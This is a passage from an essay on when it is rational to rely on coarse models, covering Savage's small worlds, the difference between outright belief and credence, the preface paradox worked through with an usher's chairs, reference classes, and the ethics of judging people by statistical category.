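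The usher also has to talk to people. "Five free" is more useful to a party of four than a list of 20 entries read aloud, even if the usher finds the list just as easy to use. This is because the listeners can only take in so much detail. Two reasoners without that limit might exchange lists instead, provided they had already agreed on what counts as a chair.

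## When it is rational to rely on a coarse model known to be inexact

People with limited time and memory can't avoid coarse models, and they usually know these models are inexact. An usher who says "the chairs are sound" knows that a chair breaks now and then, but acts as if none will. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether this is fully rational or just the best people can manage.

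### Small worlds

L. J. Savage thought that almost every real decision involves this kind of simplification. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954), he uses "the world" for whatever a person is uncertain about, and "state" for a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. A dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, have 4,096 possible states. If the person cares about only one egg, two states are enough, and each covers 2,048 states of the larger world. Savage calls the reduced version a *small world* and the full one the *grand world*.

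In principle, a person could make a single decision about how to live by choosing one plan covering every situation that might arise. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical task, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. People therefore split life into small worlds. Savage couldn't formulate rules for choosing them and thought the choice might always depend on judgement and experience.

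In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) interprets Savage as restricting his theory to small worlds, unlike modern Bayesians, who apply it everywhere. This matches how Savage expected people to use the theory. But Savage objected to using the grand world because people can't do the calculation, and he held that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle.

One of Savage's examples shows how the choice of states can change a decision. A bowl contains five good eggs for an omelette. The cook can break a sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to check it, or throw it away. Savage starts with two states, good and rotten, and assumes that a rotten egg in the bowl ruins the omelette. Savage adds that a cook who isn't sure of that should use more states. Suppose 20% of eggs are rotten, but only a quarter of those would ruin the omelette. The invented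 values below count about one unit for each egg and half a unit for washing the saucer.

| | Good (80%) | Rotten, ruins the omelette (5%) | Rotten, doesn't ruin it (15%) | Average if every rotten egg ruins it | Average after splitting "rotten" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 6 | 0 | 5 | 4.8 | 5.55 |
| Saucer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Throw away | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The saucer is the best choice when the cook considers two states, but considering three makes the bowl best. The two-state model was wrong to value a rotten egg in the bowl at 0, because the omelette that results is worth 3.75 on average. A cook who used 3.75 would get 5.55 with only two states, but would have to think about the finer states to find the 3.75.

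Expected utility gives the same answer at every level of detail if each coarse state has the right average. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) call such theories *partition-invariant* and point out that not every theory of choice is. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, for example, a cautious person can give extra weight to bad outcomes. In one version, the person starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each improvement by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. The bowl is then worth 5.19 if "rotten" is a single state worth 3.75, but 5.15 after the split. A cook offered something worth 5.17 for certain would turn it down before the split and accept it afterwards, although the eggs are the same. Thoma and Weisberg conclude that a theory like this must be applied to the grand world, which people can't do.

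Even a correct average can mislead if a prize is worth more in some circumstances than in others. Savage describes Jones, who is thinking of buying a convertible, which will suit him much better if he gets the holiday he hopes for somewhere warm. Suppose the chance of the holiday is 40%, and the convertible is worth 10 to Jones with the holiday and 2 without it, which averages 5.2. He can choose one of two free tickets. The first wins a convertible if he gets the holiday, and the second wins one if he doesn't. If Jones values a convertible at 5.2 either way, he calculates that the first ticket is worth 0.4 × 5.2 = 2.08 and the second 0.6 × 5.2 = 3.12, so he takes the second. But the first is actually worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the second 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

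Savage approached this problem from the other direction, inferring a person's probabilities from their choices. He assumed that Jones's preferences in the small world already agree with those in the grand one, so Jones takes the first ticket. An observer who thinks a convertible has one fixed value will infer that Jones expects the holiday to happen. Savage's formula for the inferred probability gives 4/5.2, or 77%, instead of 40%. He proved that a small world can satisfy all the theory's axioms and still produce a wrong probability.

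The two probabilities agree if the prize is worth the same in every state, as in a lottery where someone draws numbers from a drum. Savage thought people were unlikely to go wrong in practice, but he had no usable test, because checking the condition generally requires knowing about the grand world. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that people construct their small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares a real decision with a gambler's in a game of pure chance. This comparison is convincing for the drum but not for Jones's tickets.

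### Belief as a simplification

Most cooks simply believe that the egg is good and break it into the bowl, without calculating probabilities. Philosophers call taking something to be simply true an *outright belief*, and a degree of confidence a *credence*. How the two fit together is a puzzle. Moss explains in *Full Belief and Loose Speech* that fully believing something seems incompatible with doubting it, yet belief can hardly require complete certainty.

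On one popular view, believing something means treating a small chance of error as zero for the purpose at hand. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder defended a view of this kind in 2014, describing belief as an automatic disposition to treat something as true in reasoning, which a person can override when there is reason to.

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people can't keep credences about everything. He thought people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivialities, such as the endless consequences of what they already believe. Credences would add far more clutter. To be ready to update their credence in a single claim on any combination of ten pieces of evidence, a person would need about a thousand probabilities, and for thirty pieces, over a billion. Staffel objects in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* that storing all these probabilities isn't the only way to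 reason with credences, but agrees that outright beliefs save effort.

In Staffel's example, someone wants to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but has forgotten where the match is. They give New York and Boston a 48% chance each and Los Angeles 4%. The chance of rain is 70% in New York, 90% in Boston and 10% in Los Angeles, so the correct answer is

0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772.

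Someone who believes only that the match is in New York or Boston can average 70% and 90% to get 80%, which is close to the right answer and easier to work out.

However, ruling out Los Angeles also means raising the other two cities from 48% to 50%. Staffel calls this *pseudo-conditionalization*, because the person adjusts their credences as if they had learned that the match wasn't in Los Angeles. Adjusting every related credence whenever the context changes can take as much computation as the simplification saves. Staffel concludes that people probably do something simpler and tolerate some inconsistency. They might forget about Los Angeles, for example, but leave the other cities at 48%. The chance of rain is then 76.8% and the chance of no rain 19.2%, which add up to only 96%. Neither figure is off by more than four percentage points.

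*How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* replies that the adjustment takes much less computation if people also have outright beliefs about what influences what. For instance, an usher who believes the weather doesn't affect whether chairs break can leave the weather out of every calculation about chairs.

Staffel also concludes that if the purpose of beliefs is to save effort, a rule for how people ought to reason with them cannot be correct when following it would take as much effort as the beliefs save. Staffel compares such a rule to a university's ban on riding bicycles above walking speed, when the university provided the bicycles so that students could cross the campus faster.

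A rule that all of a person's beliefs must be consistent may be of this kind. Christopher Cherniak pointed out that even 140 independent beliefs are too many to check, because they have about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations of true and false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all. Some philosophers answer that consistency is still the ideal, and that better reasoners come closer to it. This reply is reasonable for credences, which an unlimited reasoner would also have, but it is less convincing for outright beliefs if only limited reasoners need them.

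### Twenty sound chairs

Small risks can add up to a large one. If each of 20 chairs is sound with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that they all are is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82.

An usher who treats each of 20 chairs as certainly sound will also treat it as certain that all 20 are sound. But if each chair has a 1% chance of being faulty, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them is. With 69 chairs, it is more likely than not that at least one is faulty, and with 500, the chance is over 99%. If the usher believes anything that is at least 99% likely, they will believe that each of the 500 chairs is sound, and also that at least one isn't. This is a version of the *preface paradox*, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author believes every statement in a book, but admits in the preface that some are bound to be wrong.

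How much harm such a belief does depends on the decision. Suppose the usher treats a claim as certain when there is a probability ε that it is false, and chooses whatever would be best if it were true. That choice can turn out worse than another only if the claim is false, so

expected loss ≤ ε × L,

where L is the most that another choice could have gained in that case.

Suppose someone is filming the evening, and a collapsing chair would ruin the recording and cost £500. A carpenter on standby can prevent this for £30. If the evening is an interview that uses only one chair, the expected loss is £5, and the usher is right not to hire the carpenter. If all 20 chairs are in use, the expected loss is £91, and hiring the carpenter saves £61 on average. An usher who reasons from "the chairs are sound" won't hire the carpenter in either case.

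A defender of outright belief can say that believing each chair is sound doesn't commit the usher to believing that they all are. This avoids the mistake, but the usher must then track how many uncertain beliefs each conclusion rests on, which outright belief was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another reply is that people should return to the detailed model when the stakes rise. Staffel thinks they often do. Someone may assume that a bus will arrive by six, but start to consider delays on hearing that being late would be very bad. People who are confident that a bank opens on Saturdays also tend to notice that they could be wrong when a lot depends on it. They can't decide when to switch by working out the expected utility each time, since that would require the computation that the coarse model is meant to save. Staffel leaves open how they decide.

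The limit on the loss gives them a rough test that needs little calculation. The chance that at least one of 20 chairs fails can't be more than 20 × 1% = 20%, even if the faults aren't independent, so the expected cost of a collapse is at most £100. That is well above £30, so the question is worth some thought. But an usher needs something to prompt this test. An usher who waits for the stakes to rise may miss the problem, because the number of chairs has changed but the cost of a collapse hasn't.

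Staffel also points out that treating a highly probable claim as certain makes a person's credences only slightly incoherent, so they lose little accuracy. This is a good defence of ignoring one or a few small risks, but 20 errors of one percentage point combined to produce an error of 18 points.

Here the usher would do better to believe that "about one chair in a hundred is faulty", which is nearly as easy to remember as "the chairs are sound" and works for any number of chairs. Outright belief is more useful when the risks are all different. An usher who also relies on the projector, the lights and the speaker's train can't summarise the risks with a single failure rate, and keeping a separate credence for each takes more effort than simply believing that each will work.

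### When two levels of detail disagree

The usher may get different probabilities for the same event by putting a chair in a broader or narrower category. Suppose 1% of the theatre's chairs break each year, but 4% of the folding chairs do, and chair 7 is a folding chair. The figures are consistent because the 1% is an average over all chairs. The usual rule is to use the narrower category to make a prediction about chair 7. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest category for which reliable statistics exist. Good's theorem about free information supports this.

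Narrow categories often have too few members for reliable statistics. If chair 7 is one of five blue folding chairs, and one of the five broke last year, the narrowest category gives a 20% probability of breakage based on a single accident. The usher could compromise by treating the 4% rate as equivalent to 100 earlier observations, four of them breakages. Adding the five blue chairs gives 5 in 105, or 4.8%. The right number of earlier observations depends on how much breakage rates differ between colours. Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer if chair 7 belongs to two overlapping categories, such as folding chairs and chairs by the door, and nobody has figures for folding chairs by the door.

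Sometimes the two levels contradict each other, as when people's estimates for the members of a category add up to more than their estimate for the whole category. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, but the coarse one may be right. For example, the physicians in Tel Aviv who judged a heart patient's prospects overestimated every outcome they considered separately.

A coarse model can also be more accurate than a detailed plan. In a study published in 1994, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55, longer than their average worst-case prediction of 49 days. Their predictions might have been more accurate if they had ignored their plans and asked how long such theses usually take. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had recommended this kind of forecast, which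 psychologists now call the *outside view*.

It therefore makes more sense to trust whichever level has the better record than to always trust the finer one. If there is no record, the reasoner can still consider how each number was obtained. The reasoner should prefer 40% to the 77% that an observer infers from Jones's choice of ticket, because that inference mixes up how likely the holiday is with how much Jones would enjoy the car.

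### Judging people by category

Only accuracy and effort seem to matter when someone judges a chair by its category. Some philosophers think that judging a person this way can be wrong for other reasons.

Many of them discuss an evening in 1995 when a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin, who was Black, was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. Suppose nearly all the Black men in the building were attendants, so her assumption was likely to be right. Most people would still think she had wronged him. The question is whether she wronged him only by what she did or also by what she believed.

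Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong someone, even if it is true and the evidence supports it. In one example, a waiter has good evidence that Black diners tip less on average, and concludes that a particular Black diner will tip badly. Basu starts from the fact that people care about what others think of them as well as how others treat them. The waiter regards the diner as an object to predict, and Basu holds that people owe each other more than that.

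Basu also defends a form of *moral encroachment*, the view that a belief needs more evidence if it risks wronging someone. This resembles returning to the detailed model when the stakes rise, except that the stakes are moral. It is unclear how much this helps the diner, because a waiter who gives up the belief but remains 80% confident of a bad tip hardly seems more respectful.

Buchak holds that blame requires an outright belief, and that statistics alone can't justify one. In Staffel's version of the argument, most of the people at a concert used forged tickets, so Hans, who was there, probably did too. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 tickets were forged. The organisers can calculate their losses from this figure, but if they blame everyone, they blame 100 people who paid. Staffel agrees that statistics aren't enough for blame but doubts that belief makes the difference. A civil court can find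 against someone when the claim is just over 50% likely, which is too low for belief, but not when the evidence is purely statistical.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jessie Munton (2019) argues that someone can hold an accurate generalisation and still make a non-moral mistake about how far it can be *projected*, meaning which other cases and circumstances it would hold in. Suppose chairs by the door break more often than the rest because people bump into them on the way in. An usher who knows the exact rates but thinks those chairs are badly made will expect them to keep breaking after someone moves them to the back. Similarly, someone may know exactly how few women took an engineering course last year but wrongly assume that the number would be just as low with different teaching or admissions. Munton argues that this mistake can occur with any subject, but that it helps explain why accurate generalisations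 about social groups are so often troubling.

Other philosophers reply that beliefs should be judged only by their accuracy and the effort of forming them, and that any further wrong lies in how people act. Georgi Gardiner (2018), in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, argues that the beliefs people object to usually do not fit the evidence. Franklin's case supports this. As he told the woman, all the club's attendants wore uniforms, and he wasn't wearing one. She relied on a coarse category when she could see a much better clue.

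This explanation doesn't cover Basu's waiter if he has no other information about the diner and has understood the statistics correctly. Someone who judges beliefs by their accuracy and by the effort and harm they involve also has to decide whose effort and harm to count. Using a stereotype may save the person judging some attention, though an attempt to replicate the best-known evidence for this failed, while a mistake mostly harms the person judged. Suppose a closer look takes 1 unit of effort and would prevent any mistake, and a mistake does 50 units of harm to the person judged and none to the person judging. A closer look is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2% if effort and harm to both people count equally, but never if only those to the person judging count.

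A standard based on accuracy and consequences can therefore require much more care with people than with chairs, but only if we first decide, on moral grounds, to count harm to the person judged. It still gives no reason to object to an accurate belief that never affects how anyone acts, though Basu thinks such a belief can wrong someone.
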